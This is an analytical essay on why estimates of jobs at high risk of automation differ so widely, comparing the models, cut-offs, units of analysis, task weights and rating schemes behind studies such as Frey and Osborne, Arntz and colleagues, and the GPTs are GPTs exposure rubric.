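In the fractional model, a prediction above 0.7 means that more than 70 percent of the experts, or at least 25 of the 35, would be expected to say yes about such a job. In a logit with majority labels, it means a better than 70 percent chance that most experts would say yes, even if only by a single vote. With a 75 percent consensus rule, it means a better than 70 percent chance that the label would be a yes, assuming the experts agreed enough to give the job a label.

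That assumption is false for more than half of the occupations on the list. For accountants, the share of yes answers was 0.633, so they got no label. If the logit gives accountants 0.9, that figure refers to a consensus that does not exist.

The cut-off is therefore much harder to reach in the fractional model. Only 18 of the 99 occupations had a yes-share above 0.7, while 37 had a majority of yes answers. Predictions also tend to be less extreme than the data they are based on, which makes the cut-off even harder to reach.

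The fractional model gives a low high-risk share even though it does not treat the experts as more sceptical on average. The average yes-share across the 99 occupations is 43 percent, slightly higher than the 37 percent of occupations with a majority yes. Both kinds of model also reproduce the average outcome of the workers they learn from, but their predictions are spread differently. Lorenz and colleagues found that the logit's predictions form two clusters, one high and one low, while the fractional model's form a bell shape around the middle.

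The change in spread also explains why the rankings stay the same when the shares change. The table compares the weights of five characteristics that were statistically significant in both models.

| Characteristic | Logit | Fractional |
|---|---|---|
| Working physically for a long period | −2.21 | −0.49 |
| Working in the public sector or for an NGO | −1.90 | −0.50 |
| Writing reports | −1.87 | −0.44 |
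| Using a calculator | 1.49 | 0.41 |
| Job requires higher education | −2.54 | −0.81 |

Each weight has the same sign in both models and is three to five times larger in the logit. If every weight were exactly four times larger, the two models would rank all workers identically. A worker with a weighted sum of 0.5 in the fractional model would have a sum of 2 in the logit, raising the prediction from 0.62 to 0.88. Under this approximation, the fractional model's cut-off of 0.7 is as strict as a cut-off of 0.97 would be in the logit.

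The real weights do not all shrink by the same factor. The weight on reading books is eight times larger in the logit, and the weight on taking part in live online discussions changes sign. Some individual workers must therefore change places in the ranking. But Lorenz and colleagues report that the ranking of the broadest occupational groups stays the same, with clerical support workers at the top and professionals towards the bottom. A training agency can therefore use either model to decide which groups to help first, but the estimated share of workers at high risk depends on the model.

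### Moving the cut-off

Later researchers have mostly kept Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.7, which makes their results look more comparable than they are.

Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, used a 2014 survey of about 49,000 employees in the 28 countries then in the EU. Some had described their jobs in their own words, and he used keywords to match about 3,500 of them to 68 of Frey and Osborne's 70 labelled occupations. He then fitted a logit model to the labels and applied it to everyone else in the survey. He estimated an automation probability above 0.7 for 14 percent of workers and between 0.5 and 0.7 for another 40 percent.

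Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), the OECD study behind the "14 percent" headlines, also built on Frey and Osborne's expert assessment and made predictions for individual jobs. According to a press summary reposted on beSpacific, it estimated that 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation of 0.7 or above, and that a further 32 percent had a probability between 0.5 and 0.7.

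The next table compares these results with Coelli and Borland's calculations from Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

| Source of the probabilities | Percent above 0.7 | Percent above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 48 | 64 |
| Pouliakas | 14 | 54 |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | 14 | 46 |

Frey and Osborne's high-risk share is 34 percentage points higher than Pouliakas's with a cut-off of 0.7, but only 10 points higher with a cut-off of 0.5. The studies cover different countries, so method alone doesn't explain either gap, but someone who looked only at the right-hand column would see little disagreement between the researchers.

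The table also shows that the low estimates are more sensitive to the cut-off. Most of Frey and Osborne's probabilities are near 0 or 1, so lowering the cut-off to 0.5 adds only 16 percentage points to their estimate. Pouliakas's predictions are bunched in the middle (the median worker has a 51 percent probability), so the same change adds 40 points. Predictions from a fractional model are bunched too, so we should expect the Austrian estimate of 12 percent to be sensitive to the cut-off, but Lorenz and colleagues report a share only for a cut-off of 0.7.

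Journalists can change the cut-off without saying so. The summary on beSpacific gives a total of 210 million jobs at risk. If that were 14 percent of all jobs, the 32 countries would have 1.5 billion workers, more than their entire population. The total must also include jobs with an automation probability between 0.5 and 0.7. A reader could easily think that 14 percent and 210 million refer to the same jobs.

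One way to avoid the problem is to report the whole distribution, as Pouliakas does by giving shares for four bands of risk. Another is to add up the predicted values, but the meaning of the total depends on what those values measure. Under the fractional model, the total would be the average share of experts saying yes, multiplied by the number of workers. This is a reasonable summary of expert opinion, but not a count of the jobs that machines could do.

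### Does the choice of model explain the gap between studies?

Arntz and colleagues attributed their low estimates to differences between workers in the same occupation, which Frey and Osborne's method ignores. They estimated 12 percent for Austria, while Jeremy Bowles had earlier estimated 54 percent by applying Frey and Osborne's results to Austrian employment.

The Austrian team has changed its explanation for this gap. *Back to the Future* (Lorenz and Stephany, 2018), the first version of the study, attributed it mainly to the choice of model and not to differences between workers. *The Future of Employment Revisited: How Model Selection Determines Automation Forecasts* (Stephany and Lorenz, 2021), a preprint, repeated the claim. The 2023 article replaces "determines" with "affects" and attributes the gap to both the choice of model and differences between workers. All three versions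 use the same survey of 35 experts.

In the earlier versions, they argued that if differences between workers explained the low estimates, any model of individual jobs should give a low estimate. Their logit was a model of individual jobs, but it put 45 percent of workers at high risk, close to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. The fractional model put 12 percent at high risk, which matched Arntz and colleagues' estimate.

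The close match with the older figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Austrian experts answered an easier question than the Oxford raters, about a different list of occupations and a different country. If their question had been as demanding as Frey and Osborne's, the Austrian experts would presumably have answered yes less often, and neither figure would have matched.

The comparison within the Austrian data is more informative but incomplete. Separating the two causes requires four results, from a binary (logit) and a fractional model, each with individual jobs and with occupations as the unit. Lorenz and colleagues report all but the binary model with occupations. Switching the fractional model from occupations to individual jobs lowers the high-risk share from 20 to 12 percent, a result they added only in the 2023 article. With individual jobs as the unit, switching from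 the logit to the fractional model lowers the share from 45 to 12 percent.

If the missing result is B, the full gap to explain is B − 12 points. Changing the unit first attributes B − 45 points to the unit and 33 to the model. Changing the model first attributes B − 20 points to the model and 8 to the unit. The two orders agree only if B is 53. If B were 70, the effect of the unit would be 25 points in the first order and 8 in the second. Using Bowles's 54 percent for B would make the two orders agree almost exactly, but only by coincidence, because his figure comes from the Oxford labels.

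Differences in the samples also complicate the comparison. The logit with the 75 percent rule used data from 868 workers and the fractional model used data from 1,658, because the fractional model could include the contested occupations. The result for the 50 percent rule suggests that much of the effect Lorenz and colleagues attribute to the choice of model may come from the choice of which occupations to leave out. In the 2021 preprint, Stephany and Lorenz wrote that lowering the rule towards 50 percent brought "no significant changes", but gave no shares. The 2023 table shows that it almost halves the logit's high-risk share. Lorenz and colleagues now warn that binary models are highly sensitive to the consensus rule and call the choice of rule subjective.

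Pouliakas's study fits poorly with the claim that binary models produce large high-risk shares. He fitted a logit to individual jobs, using labels of 0 or 1 from occupations that Frey and Osborne were confident about, and found only 14 percent above the cut-off. Lorenz and colleagues cite his result as evidence that low estimates do not depend on PIAAC data, but they don't discuss his use of a binary model.

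The likely explanation is that binary labels allow extreme predictions, but the model produces them only if the workers' characteristics separate the labels well. If the characteristics contained no information about the labels, a logit would give every worker the same probability, equal to the proportion of 1s in the training data. For Pouliakas that proportion is 55 percent, so nobody would be above 0.7. His model may have been close to this situation. It used only a few summary measures of the skills that workers said their jobs needed, and matching by keyword must have put some people in the wrong occupation. When he used the full list of skills instead of the summaries, the share above 0.7 rose from 14 to about 20 percent, and the share below 0.3 also rose. The Austrian logit used much more information, including 40 tasks and many personal characteristics.

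In all of these estimates, a low share of high-risk jobs can mean either that few jobs are at risk or that the model is bad at telling jobs apart, and the share alone does not show which.

### Which model fits better

The team has also changed which model it prefers. In 2021 Stephany and Lorenz favoured the logit because it scored 347 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better, against 1,122 for the fractional model. The AIC is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of weights and ln L measures how well the predictions fit the data.

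AIC can compare models only if they are fitted to the same outcomes for the same workers. Here the logit was fitted to 541 workers and the fractional model to 995, and because AIC adds up over workers, it will usually be higher for the larger group. The more basic problem is that the outcomes differ. If a job has a yes-share of 0.6 and the fractional model predicts exactly 0.6, the job still adds 1.35 to AIC, because ln L counts disagreement between experts as prediction error. If the label is 1 and the logit predicts 0.95, the job adds only 0.10. A fractional model that predicts every share exactly could therefore have a worse AIC than a mediocre logit.

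In the 2023 article, Lorenz and colleagues prefer the fractional model. For workers outside the training data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with actual outcomes, compared with slightly above 0.6 for the logit. From this they infer that lower shares of jobs at risk are more plausible than higher ones. The article's AIC scores still favour the logit, at 591 against 1,861 for the fractional model, but as before, the two scores are not comparable.

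The correlations are not comparable either, because one is with yes-shares and the other is with labels of 0 or 1, and correlations with labels tend to be lower. For example, suppose a logit correctly gives half of all jobs a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. Those probabilities would have a correlation of only 0.6 with the labels, because a job with a probability of 0.8 still gets a 0 one time in five.

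Even a fair comparison of correlations would not support the inference about shares. Like the AUC, correlation stays the same if all predictions move proportionally closer to their average. Predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for three jobs have the same correlation with the outcomes as predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but only the first set puts a job above the cut-off.

A better test would hold out some occupations, use both models to predict the probability that a randomly chosen expert would say yes about each one, and score the predictions with a measure that penalises misplaced confidence. The fractional model would probably score better, since it is fitted to predict this probability. The logit would do badly on jobs such as secretary, where it might give a probability near 1 even though 4 in 10 experts said no.

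The two main results, the logit's 45 percent and the fractional model's 12 percent, are the same in the 2021 and 2023 versions, although both training samples grew by more than half. The linear discriminant analysis result rose from 46 to 48 percent.

### What disagreement between experts means

If the fractional model did better on that test, this would show that it better predicts what experts say. Whether it also better predicts automation depends on why the experts disagree.

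A yes-share may work like a probability. If 60 percent of experts say yes because the evidence is mixed, 0.6 may be a sensible estimate of the chance that machines will take over a significant part of the work. Converting it to 1 would then create false certainty, and the fractional model, which keeps the prediction at 0.6, would be the right choice.

But suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that each expert judges independently and is right 60 percent of the time. If 21 of the 35 say yes and 14 say no, the odds in favour of yes are (0.6/0.4)^(21−14), or about 17 to 1, which is a probability of about 94 percent. The majority label is then much closer to the truth than the yes-share, and the fractional model is misleading.

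The Austrian experts were probably not this independent. Many came from the same meetups or heard about the survey from one another, and they had probably followed the same news about the same technologies. If they share mistakes, their 35 opinions carry much less information than 35 independent ones would, and the right probability lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.94. The cut-off of 0.7 falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the survey whether such a job should count as high risk.

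The experts may also have agreed about the technology but interpreted the question differently. Someone who thinks machines will take over 40 percent of a secretary's tasks could reasonably answer yes or no, depending on what "a significant degree" means to them. The yes-share would then partly measure how much of the work machines could take over, and neither model's prediction would be a probability. We can't use the Austrian data to tell these explanations apart, because the experts could only answer yes or no and couldn't record how sure they were or how much of the job they had in mind.

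## Choosing occupations, individual jobs or tasks as the unit

Frey and Osborne gave every worker in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz and colleagues object that people in the same occupation often do different things, and that many workers in supposedly high-risk occupations spend part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. They add that when computers spread through workplaces, most of the adjustment came from changes in what people did within their occupations.

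Frey and Osborne give bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but in a US survey of what workers do, only 24 percent of these clerks do their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople have a probability of 0.92, and only 4 percent work without either.

Using one value per occupation can understate the high-risk share as well as overstate it. Suppose high risk means a probability above 0.7, and half the workers in an occupation have jobs with a probability of 0.85 and the other half 0.45. The average is 0.65, so a forecast for the whole occupation counts nobody as high risk, although half of them are. If the two halves were at 0.95 and 0.55, the average would be 0.75 and the forecast would count everybody. The direction of the error depends on where the averages fall, and only data on individual workers can show which way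 it goes.

### From occupation values to individual workers

Arntz and colleagues looked for the answer in PIAAC. Because its two-digit codes did not identify a worker's exact occupation, they treated the right probability as missing information and estimated it in five steps:

1. They gave each US worker the probabilities of all the occupations that matched the worker's code, with a separate row of data for each candidate.
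2. They split the worker's weight equally between the rows.
3. They fitted a fractional model that predicts the probability from the worker's tasks and other characteristics. These are the same on all of a worker's rows, so each worker gets one prediction.
4. They compared the prediction with each candidate and moved weight towards the closer ones.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 until the weights settled, then counted the workers with a prediction of at least 0.7.

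In step 4, the weight of candidate j is

w_j = φ(ŷ − y_j) / Σ_k φ(ŷ − y_k)

where ŷ is the prediction, y_j is the candidate's probability and φ is the standard normal density (the bell curve). Suppose the model predicts 0.4 for a worker whose candidates are 0.05 and 0.95. The formula gives them weights of 52 and 48 percent, so the model continues to learn from an almost even mix of a very safe occupation and a very risky one. This pulls its predictions towards the middle. The closer candidate would gain more if Arntz and colleagues had rescaled the gaps first, but they don't mention doing so.

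The model uses 25 tasks. PIAAC records how often a worker does each one, and Arntz and colleagues converted these frequencies into shares of working time. More time spent influencing people, giving presentations or programming lowers the prediction, while more time spent selling or using the fingers and hands raises it. The model also includes sex, age, education, income, test scores and several facts about the employer.

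The model put 9 percent of US workers at high risk, although the average predicted risk was 38 percent. Arntz and colleagues then applied the model to 20 other countries. The high-risk share ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Austria, Germany and Spain.

*Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) reports that accounting for differences between individual jobs lowers the share at high risk from 38 to 9 percent, all else equal. According to an essay published by Policy Network, the 38 percent comes from applying Frey and Osborne's occupation-based approach with the same cut-off of 0.7. The first 9 points of the drop from Frey and Osborne's 47 percent therefore occur before individual differences have any effect, presumably because of the different sample and the broad occupation codes. The other 29 points come from replacing Frey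 and Osborne's values with the model's predictions.

### Two other ways to estimate the share

In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini also made predictions for individual workers in PIAAC, but they started from the 70 Oxford labels instead of Frey and Osborne's finished probabilities. They used a Canadian sample with four-digit ISCO codes to find workers in the labelled occupations. They chose survey questions that correspond to the three bottlenecks and left out demographic characteristics such as sex and age. They also tried the method on national data from Germany and the UK.

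Both studies used workers' answers about their tasks to predict one value for the whole job. Neither team rated any tasks, so the common label "task-based" can mislead. For example, the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) incorrectly describes Nedelkoska and Quintini as evaluating the automatability of each task within a job.

In 2015, the German labour market researchers Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes classified tasks directly, without using the Oxford labels. For each German occupation, they calculated the share of tasks that computers or computer-controlled machines could do. They found that 15 percent of jobs were in occupations where this share was above 70 percent, according to Arntz and colleagues. Later researchers have had people or language models rate tasks one by one.

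| Study | Unit of analysis | Input | Model | Cut-off | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Occupation | 70 Oxford labels and nine O\*NET scores | Gaussian process | Probability of 0.7 | US: 47 percent |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual job | Frey and Osborne's probabilities, workers' tasks and characteristics | Fractional | Probability of 0.7 | US: 9 percent |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Individual job | Oxford labels and workers' answers about bottleneck tasks | Linear | Probability of 0.7 | 32 countries: 14 percent |
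| Dengler and Matthes | Occupation, from its tasks | Direct judgements of tasks | None (a share of tasks) | 70 percent of tasks | Germany: 15 percent |

Dengler and Matthes's cut-off looks like the others, but it refers to the percentage of an occupation's tasks that machines could do. An occupation at 80 percent would be above the cut-off, yet it would get a 0 on Frey and Osborne's question because machines could not do all of its tasks. Despite this more generous rule, Dengler and Matthes found a much lower share than Frey and Osborne. They must have judged the tasks more strictly, unless German jobs are very different. Their result also shows that researchers can get a low estimate without using individual jobs as the unit.

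Arntz and colleagues note that their 12 percent figure for Germany is close to Dengler and Matthes's 15 percent. It is also close to the 13 percent of German employees who said in a government survey that a machine was likely to replace their job. These similarities are weak support for the 12 percent figure, because the three figures measure different things and two of them depend on a cut-off.

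Studies that use the same unit can still disagree widely. Osborne and Frey point out that Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates range from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia; Arntz and colleagues put Norway at 10 percent and Slovakia at 11 percent. Both teams used individual jobs, PIAAC data and a cut-off of 0.7, so other choices, such as the inputs or the way they used the Oxford judgements, must explain why the Slovak figure tripled.

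### Working back from occupations to tasks

*Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016) asks what it means for a job to be 87 percent automatable. It could mean that machines could do 87 percent of the job's tasks completely, or that each task has an 87 percent chance of being automated. The paper tries to infer a probability for each task from Frey and Osborne's probabilities for occupations.

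Their method, a linear program, searches for the task probabilities that best meet a set of conditions. For each job, the average of the task probabilities, weighted by each task's share of the work, has to be within 1 percent of Frey and Osborne's value:

Σ s_k p_k ≈ P

Here s_k is the share of task k, p_k is its probability and P is the job's probability. Many sets of task probabilities satisfy this. For example, a job with a probability of 0.5 and two tasks with equal shares could have one task at 1 and the other at 0, or both at 0.5. To choose among them, the program makes the probabilities of related tasks in different jobs as similar as possible, using O\*NET's list of which tasks are related.

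Nearly every task ended up with a probability of 0 or 1. Brandes and Wattenhofer welcome this because people who know a job can more easily criticise the results. But linear programs tend to push values to their limits, so the pattern may come from the method instead of the tasks. The results for judges, whose overall probability is 0.40, are hard to believe. "Write decisions on cases" gets a 1, while researching legal issues and writing opinions on them gets a 0.

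The inference holds only if Frey and Osborne's values are right, related tasks are about equally automatable, and the estimated shares reflect how people spend their time. A job's probability must also be the average of its task probabilities, which doesn't fit Frey and Osborne's question about whether machines could do all the tasks. If a job has ten tasks, each with an independent 0.9 chance of being automatable, the average is 0.9 but the chance that all ten are automatable is about 0.35.

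The method works better as a way to find inconsistencies. Brandes and Wattenhofer removed one job at a time and predicted its probability from related tasks in other jobs. For more than half of the jobs, the prediction was within 20 percentage points of Frey and Osborne's value, but a few were very far apart:

| Job | Frey and Osborne | Predicted from related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation and benefits managers | 96 percent | 9.1 percent |
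| First-line supervisors of production workers | 1.6 percent | 83 percent |
| Chemists | 10 percent | 42 percent |
| Judges | 40 percent | 50 percent |

Brandes and Wattenhofer prefer their own figure for compensation managers, but think the right figure for production supervisors is between theirs and Frey and Osborne's. A large gap between the two figures is a good reason to look at a job again, but a small one is less informative because Frey and Osborne could have made the same mistake about all the related jobs.

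### Weighting the tasks

Anyone who combines tasks into a score for a job must decide how much each task counts. For example, a bookkeeper might have four tasks, two of which a machine could do.

| Task | Could a machine do it? | Frequency | Importance (1 to 5) | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices | Yes | Daily | 3 | 100 |
| Reconcile bank accounts | Yes | Weekly | 4 | 28 |
| Answer customers' questions | No | Daily | 4 | 20 |
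| Explain the accounts to the owner | No | Monthly | 5 | 12 |

The job's score is the weight of the automatable tasks divided by the total weight. With equal weights it is 2/4, or 0.50. Weighting by importance gives 7/16, or 0.44. Weighting by frequency gives 0.57 if we follow the PIAAC studies and count a daily task as 1, a weekly task as 1/2 and a monthly task as 1/7. Weighting by hours gives 128/160, or 0.80.

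Only the score based on hours is above 0.7, although all the scores use the same judgements about the tasks. Under Frey and Osborne's rule, the job would get a 0 whatever the weights.

Weighting tasks by hours is the natural choice for estimating how much labour machines could take over. Weighting them by importance may be more relevant to whether the employer would still need a bookkeeper, since twelve hours of explaining the accounts could be the main reason for having one. Frequency is a poor substitute for either, because in this example it gives an hour of customers' questions each day the same weight as five hours of invoices.

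Researchers often use task frequency in place of working time because the surveys record it. Arntz and colleagues' shares of working time are actually shares of frequency. They also assume that people do one task at a time, but a shop assistant who is selling something is usually exchanging information too. Brandes and Wattenhofer also started from frequencies, which O\*NET records in seven categories from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". They required more frequent tasks to get at least as much weight as less frequent ones, and kept the weights similar for related jobs. Without timing either task, they estimated that judges spend 8.5 percent of their time supervising other judges and staff and 4.0 percent sentencing defendants.

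### Carrying occupation values to other countries

An occupation's automation probability can also change when researchers apply it to another country. *The Future of Work* (Foster and Wilson, 2019) explains how Frey and Osborne adapted their US probabilities to the UK. They matched the US occupations to ISCO codes, then matched those to British codes. ISCO has fewer codes, so they merged some occupations and averaged their probabilities.

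Suppose a crosswalk merges two US occupations with automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35. With equal weights, the merged occupation gets 0.65, which is below the high-risk cut-off, so none of its workers count as high risk. If the riskier occupation has 60 percent of the weight, the merged value is 0.71 and all of the workers count as high risk. A small change in the weights can move a whole occupation across the cut-off, and weights based on US employment may be wrong for another country.

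*The time-less threat of automation* (2024), a study of employment in Australia, could match Frey and Osborne's values to only 335 of 475 occupations.

The next table compares estimates that transfer Frey and Osborne's occupation values with estimates that use Arntz and colleagues' method for individual jobs. The Australian figures come from earlier studies that *The time-less threat of automation* cites.

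| Country | Occupation values transferred | Individual jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 54 percent | 12 percent |
| Finland | About 35 percent | 7 percent |
| Germany | 59 percent | 12 percent |
| Australia | 44 percent | About 9 percent |

Applying US estimates for each occupation to other countries assumes that an occupation is equally automatable everywhere. If so, Austria's 54 percent and Finland's 35 percent should differ from the US figure of 47 percent only because the countries have different mixes of occupations. Arntz and colleagues provide a rough check on this assumption by separating the effect of the occupational mix from the effect of differences between workers in the same occupation.

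In Arntz and colleagues' results, Austria's high-risk share is 3.2 percentage points above that of the US, and the mix of occupations explains none of the difference. Finland's share is 2.4 points below that of the US, but its mix of occupations alone would have put it 0.9 points above. The transferred estimate for Finland is 12 points below the US figure, so the mix seems to raise Finland's share in one calculation and lower it in the other. Differences in how the researchers matched occupation codes may partly explain this. The check is not exact, because Arntz and colleagues used broad occupation codes and different risk values.

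Using individual jobs avoids assuming that Finnish and American workers in the same occupation do the same tasks, but it still assumes that workers with the same tasks and characteristics face the same automation risk in both countries.

### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey accept that individual data can capture differences their method misses, but they think those differences are probably minor. They argue that a taxi driver or cashier does much the same job everywhere, and that all truck drivers will be exposed if self-driving trucks arrive. They asked the OECD to publish its results by occupation, since two or three occupations might account for the whole 14 percent. In 2020, Frey was still complaining to the New Statesman that the OECD had not shown "a single plot or figure" with this breakdown.

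Arntz and colleagues offer their US results by occupation for download, but their example of retail salespeople supports Osborne and Frey on this point. If 96 percent of salespeople do group work or deal with people face to face, the occupation is quite uniform in that respect. The example challenges the value of 0.92, but someone rating the whole occupation could have made the same objection. Bookkeeping clerks are a better example of variation, because about a quarter of them work without either kind of contact.

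Osborne and Frey also argue that firms simplify work to take advantage of new machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. If firms simplify work in this way, today's variation in tasks protects workers less than it seems to. That is plausible, but Arntz and colleagues expect workers to adapt too, by moving to tasks that machines can't do. Data on current tasks cannot show which effect will be larger.

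Their most technical criticism is that Arntz and colleagues use personal characteristics as inputs, so a female taxi driver with a PhD seems safer than a man who has driven for decades. We can check this with the published weights, assuming the model uses the usual logistic curve. If the model predicts 0.70 for a man with a medium level of education, it predicts 0.69 for an otherwise identical woman, and 0.64 if she has a degree. Sex therefore has little effect, but education can move a worker across the cut-off.

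Arntz and colleagues put 44 percent of US workers with only lower secondary schooling at high risk of automation, against 1 percent or less of those with a university degree. Some of that difference may come from using education to make the predictions. Education could still be a legitimate input if it indicates tasks that the survey missed, such as more complex work by better-educated accountants.

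Osborne and Frey point out that their model has a higher AUC than Nedelkoska and Quintini's when predicting labels not used in training. This is evidence that their model ranks occupations better, but not that 47 percent is a more accurate estimate than 14 percent.

### How much of the gap comes from the unit

Osborne and Frey doubted that differences within occupations could explain such a large gap, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose their probability for each occupation is the correct average for its workers. No worker can have a probability above 1, so in an occupation with an average of 0.9, at most a third of the workers can be below 0.7. Coelli and Borland found that 31 percent of US workers were in occupations above 0.9. At least two-thirds of these workers, or about 21 percent of all workers, would still be at high risk however much their tasks varied.

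An estimate of 9 percent is therefore impossible unless the averages for some occupations fall too. They might fall for a good reason, such as evidence that most salespeople do work that is harder to automate than Frey and Osborne judged. But they can also fall because the model can't tell occupations apart, as may have happened in Pouliakas's study. Suppose half of all workers were in an occupation with an automation probability of 0.95, half were in one at 0.05, and everyone gave the same survey answers. The model would predict 0.5 for everyone, and the high-risk share would drop from 50 percent to zero without any differences within occupations.

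The 2017 comparison between 38 and 9 percent doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the 38 percent comes directly from Frey and Osborne's values while the 9 percent comes from a model's predictions. A cleaner test would fit the same fractional model twice, once to each worker's own answers and once to the average answers in each occupation. The closest available test is Lorenz and colleagues' Austrian comparison, where the share fell from 20 to 12 percent. If the effect in the US were also about 8 points, the unit would account for less than a third of the 29-point fall, and most of the rest would come from the model and the coarse occupation codes.

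## Choosing the raters and the rating scale

Researchers who have tasks or skills rated directly don't need to work back from values for whole occupations. But they must decide whom to ask, what to show the raters, which answers to allow, which technology they should consider, and how to handle disagreement between them. The same choices arise when the rater is a language model, as in many recent studies.

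### Experts, crowd workers and people who do the job

Osborne returned to the problem in 2019 with Duckworth and Graham. For *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, they surveyed more than 150 academics and industry experts in machine learning, robotics and AI, and collected over 4,500 ratings of how automatable particular tasks were at the time. They trained a model on these ratings to estimate the automatability of more than 2,000 work activities. The ratings applied to single tasks and could express degrees of automatability, unlike the labels from the Oxford workshop.

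For *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022), an OECD working paper, Lassébie and Quintini instead asked experts from several fields of AI to rate about 100 skills and abilities, then linked the ratings to occupations through O\*NET. This needs far fewer ratings, because one rating of finger dexterity applies to every job that uses it. But a mistake in that rating also affects all of those jobs, and the same ability can be easy to automate on an assembly line and hard in an operating theatre. They found that even in the jobs at highest risk, only 18 to 27 percent of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable.

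Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) asked raters about the properties of tasks rather than about what machines can do. Their rubric for "suitability for machine learning" lists more than 20 statements about a task, for example that it has clear inputs and outputs, and raters mark how far they agree with each on a five-point scale. The raters were crowd workers, who can judge whether a task has clear outputs without knowing much about machine learning. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that relying on non-experts may make such assessments less accurate.

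Averaging so many answers also narrows the range of scores. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) compares 750 occupations, whose suitability scores range only from 2.60 to 3.55, with half between 2.84 and 3.12. A small change in a cut-off near 3 would therefore reclassify many occupations.

Crowd workers also linked AI applications to human abilities for the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) by Felten and colleagues. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how 2,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, 200 for each AI application, judged whether the application could be used for each of 52 O\*NET abilities. Felten and colleagues rescaled the results to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The index can therefore rank occupations, but it can't show what share of an occupation's work AI could do, since a score of 1 means only that the occupation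 is more exposed than most.

AI experts may know little about the jobs they rate, and the people who do those jobs may not know what AI can do. One solution is to show workers the technology's output, as Mertens and colleagues did in their study of text-based tasks. The March 2026 version used more than 17,000 evaluations by workers from the jobs concerned. These raters had to judge whether a piece of work was good enough, which is easier than guessing what a model could produce. But this method is slow and expensive, and it can't cover technology that doesn't exist yet.

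### What happens to disagreement

Experts disagree about individual tasks too. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts from universities and companies rated how well current systems could automate tasks and how much human involvement the tasks needed. Their agreement was 0.54 for automation and 0.51 for human involvement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

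At least two experts rated each task, and the researchers collected extra reviews to keep the standard deviation of the task's ratings at 1 or below. This is a reasonable way to catch careless answers, but it also removes the strongest disagreements, which may be the best evidence that a task is hard to judge or that its description is ambiguous.

Experts can also discuss their differences. Kalamova describes an OECD exercise in which computer scientists rated whether AI and robots could take performance tests covering 13 tasks. They had a week to complete an online survey and revise their answers. A week later, they saw how the group had rated each test and discussed the results for three hours with two occupational psychologists. The procedure ran twice within three months.

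Discussion can reveal that two raters interpreted a question differently, which the share of raters who answered yes cannot show. It can also lead raters to follow the most confident speaker, which makes their answers less independent. Ideally, a study would publish the ratings from before and after the discussion, so readers could see how much of the agreement the discussion produced.

### The exposure rubric in "GPTs are GPTs"

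Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, produced the most widely used exposure ratings for language models. Their raters gave each task one of four labels:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The language model can't halve the time the task takes without lowering quality |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone, through an interface such as ChatGPT, can halve the time |
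| E2, exposure through software | The model alone may not, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would |
| E3, exposure through images | The model could save significant time if it came with a system that views and creates images |

Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise using OpenAI's most powerful language model, which could take inputs of up to 2,000 words and had no information about the past year's events. In the examples they received, repairing factory equipment is E0 because it requires manual work. Negotiating a contract is E2 because software could help to resolve the dispute, but many people would have to agree to use it.

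An E1 label concerns a system that existed at the time, while an E2 label concerns software that someone might build. Eloundou and colleagues merge E3 into E2 in their analysis. None of the labels requires a machine to do the whole task, so an occupation could be 100 percent exposed even if people still had to do half the work.

### Three ways to count tasks that need extra software

An occupation's score depends on how much credit its E2 tasks receive. Eloundou and colleagues calculate three scores, where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of tasks with each label:

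α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Their human ratings give survey researchers an α of 75.0 percent and a β of 84.4 percent. β is halfway between α and ζ, so ζ must be 2 × 84.4 − 75.0, or 93.8 percent. An occupation with 16 equally weighted tasks, 12 rated E1, three E2 and one E0, would have these scores (12/16, 13.5/16 and 15/16).

The choice makes little difference to survey researchers because most of their exposure is direct. For the whole workforce it makes an enormous difference.

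| Score | Average share of tasks exposed, human ratings | Average share of tasks exposed, GPT-4 ratings | Workers with over half their tasks exposed, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 15 percent | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| β | 31 percent | 35 percent | 19 percent |
| ζ | 47 percent | 56 percent | 49 percent |

The last column changes by 46 percentage points although every rating stays the same. Eloundou and colleagues prefer β, which gives the 19 percent in their abstract. They explain the half weight as an allowance for the extra investment the software would require, but this doesn't explain why the weight is a half and not a quarter.

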